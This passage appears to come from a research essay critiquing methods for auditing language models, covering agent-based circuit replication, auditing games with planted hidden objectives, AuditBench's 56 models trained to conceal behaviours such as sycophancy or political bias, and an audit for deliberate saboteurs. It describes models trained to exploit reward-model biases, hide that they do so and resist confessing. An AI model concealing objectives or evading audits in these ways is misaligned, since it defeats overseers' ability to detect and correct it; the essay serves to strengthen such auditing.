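
At α = 0.7 the false peak is more than twice as high as the true one. But the agent starts with results for ten prompts. If each prompt's results are shuffled differently, the false peak falls on a different kind of word each time, while the true peak is always on the recipient. A careful reader could still find this pattern, so an agent that relies entirely on evidence could produce the flat stretch.

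Haklay and colleagues conclude from the drop at high α that memorisation alone can't explain the results. That seems right, but the drop doesn't show that memory contributed nothing at α = 0. Shuffled results give the agent misleading evidence rather than none, and an agent that remembers the circuit might stop relying on its memory when the results contradict it. A run with no results would better show how well Claude can do from memory alone.

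### When the published answer is doubtful

Replicating a published analysis is a good test only if the analysis is right. In the Pythia circuit, the original researchers labelled one head a "previous token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

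They had similar doubts about the 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that supposedly fetch the item from the right box. By their figures for 500 prompts, only 12 of these heads attended most strongly to the correct item more than half the time, and one did so only 2 per cent of the time. Another head's output favoured a wrong item 66 per cent of the time. The label isn't necessarily wrong for the group, because with about seven items in a prompt, a head that finds the right one 30 per cent of the time may still be helping. But an agent could lose a point for describing such a head accurately and would gain one for remembering the label.

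Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it then writes to the residual stream. The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the probabilities for the next word move, using the Jensen–Shannon distance D, which is 0 for identical probabilities:

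distance(head 1, head 2) = ½ (D after swapping where + D after swapping what).

They average this over 40 prompts for every pair of heads, then ask whether a proposed grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, a is its average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores.

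| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The later-year circuit is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group. On the other circuits, both systems beat random grouping but mostly fall short of the published groups. Their results vary a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. Higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more closely with the published groups, except on Pythia, where the correlation was close to zero.

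The score is most useful for choosing among several runs of the same agent, which is one of the uses Haklay and colleagues suggest. It can't validate an explanation, because it doesn't depend on the written descriptions. An agent could group the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. In the circuit with heads that fetch items, for example, the published grouping scores 0.17 even though the description fits many of the heads badly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also count as similar, whatever they do. The score doesn't detect recall either, since an agent that remembered the published groups would get the published score. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems.

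### A target with a secret about its own training

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Marks and colleagues (2025) gave this task to four human teams, three found the hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same design to test NLAs, with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target's training included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper on reward models, the models that score answers during training. The invented paper lists 52 things that all reward models supposedly favour, from chocolate in recipes to not telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor has to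 discover that the target knows it is exploiting flaws in reward models, so noticing a single bias such as the chocolate is not enough.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools had already played this game, winning 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability helped earlier agents when a sparse autoencoder had been trained on the target's own training data, but the autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on general text.

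According to Anthropic, the agent won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13 per cent, because the agent and its set-up were different.

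The agent could have recognised a published model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor because, they write, it doesn't know of Marks and colleagues' paper. That is only partly reassuring, as Claude's guesses about the box circuit show. The arm without NLAs is better evidence that the agent didn't remember the answer, since an agent that did should have succeeded there too. But the agent might still have had a weaker memory that it could recall only with a hint from the NLA.

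The NLA also started with relevant knowledge, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had learned about the invented paper. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study even on generic prompts, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. The difference matters less than usual in this audit, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the target. But if the name came from the verbalizer's weights, the explanation isn't evidence that the target was representing reward models when it added the chocolate. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show where the name came from.

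The choice of layer also depended on prior knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the target model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the main evaluations, often mentioned individual biases but never the reward-model terms. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

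Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader's scores matched theirs. The clause is defensible, but it rewards evidence that an agent with only a chat window can't produce. And because they tuned the rules on those same 22 reports, the match doesn't show how well the grader would agree with people on new ones.

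The agent's prior expectations didn't always help it. When it could search the whole training set, it mostly looked in the later stages, apparently because it expected misalignment to start there. It did better when it could search only the earlier data, where it found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". In that condition, any effect the NLA had was to distract the agent.

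### An audit of 56 models

AuditBench extends the game to 56 targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of training to stop the target from confessing. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten predictions each time. It succeeded if any of the ten described the planted behaviour.

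Every agent could chat with the target, and one arm had nothing else. The table compares it with some of the others.

| Added tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the reply supplied | 51.6 |
| Many varied prompts where the target writes the user's message | 53.2 |
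| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0 |

A second language model wrote the prompts for the last three. None of them involves examining the target's internals. The five tools that do, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models, those trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger protection.

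An auditor could easily overrate these tools without the chat-only arm. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for agents with chat alone. Activation oracles raised that to 14 of 16, but two of the methods that only generate prompts reached 15 each. That model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

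The agents' expectations affected what they found. Those with Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions, and half of them followed up on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that chat-only agents almost never raised. They identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. When summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, agents mistook this for sycophancy, a more familiar fault.

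AuditBench has no condition in which the agent never interacts with the target. Because the agent makes ten predictions, it has room for generic guesses, and many lists would probably include flattery, deference and emotional attachment. If ten generic guesses covered 3 of the 14 behaviours, an agent with no evidence would succeed 21 per cent of the time, close to the 22.2 per cent average across tools on the hardest models.

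### What researchers expect to find

Two of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' investigations show how much the order of events matters. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, a simple text search of the explanations found frequent early mentions of that language and almost none of other foreign languages.

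The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training data of this kind. This is fairly strong evidence that the NLA had given them a useful lead, because they formed the hypothesis before finding the data, and because a text search doesn't depend on interpreting ambiguous sentences. It doesn't show that those data caused every non-English reply to an English prompt.

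Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer to a maths problem after working out the right one. Before using NLAs to investigate, the researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers. They may have been right, but someone who reads long, partly false explanations with a theory in mind will more easily notice the passages that fit it.

### Remedies and their costs

An auditor can't recall the answer if nobody has written about the target. For circuits, this takes a lot of work, because people have to analyse a new circuit and then keep the answer private. Planted behaviours take less work, since a language model can generate most of the training data. However, Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and data because other researchers need them, and later agents may learn the answers from them. Even when a target is unpublished, an auditor can still guess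 its secret if it is one that any auditor would suspect.

Asking the agent what it already knows takes almost no effort. Researchers should ask in a separate session, so that the answer doesn't influence the investigation, and should also ask for the agent's best guess. The same judge can then score the guess, which gives a baseline for measuring what the experiments add. Even tools with a good record need this baseline. The tools that failed to help on CHIVE had all helped in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in developers' safety reports don't include a comparison with such a baseline.

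An auditor as blind as Pfungst's questioners shouldn't even know whether the target is hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an agent picked out three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and didn't flag two benign ones. Including benign models makes this a better test, but there were only two. An auditor with a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent would clear both a quarter of the time, and one who knew that three of the five were saboteurs could guess all five correctly one time in ten.

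Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Agents can start afresh each time, but the person who chooses their layers and prompts must not know the secret either. Success rates will probably fall under this condition, but they will be closer to what an audit of a new model could achieve.

A blind judge shouldn't see the head's number or which tools the agent had. The tools are hard to hide when a report quotes an NLA as its evidence, but one judge can grade the conclusion alone while another checks the evidence. When researchers can list the candidate answers in advance, the judge can also try to match each report to its target, which makes the rate of lucky matches easy to calculate.

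Writing down the expected result before reading the explanations conflicts with one of the main uses of NLAs, suggesting ideas that nobody had. To do both, researchers can explore one set of transcripts, write down what they expect, and test that prediction on another set. This requires enough examples for both sets, and a rare behaviour may provide only a handful.

The most direct test of whether the agent uses evidence is to give it false tool output. Researchers could give it the results for an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, but label them as a name mover's. The agent should describe an induction head if it follows the evidence and a name mover if it relies on memory. In the auditing game, they could supply NLA explanations of an ordinary Haiku's activations on the same prompts. If the agent still won as often, its success wouldn't depend on information the NLA got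 from the target's activations. These tests require extra runs and can't be part of a real audit. They can also be hard to interpret, because an agent that compares the false results with its other experiments and rightly stops trusting them may look like one that relies on memory.
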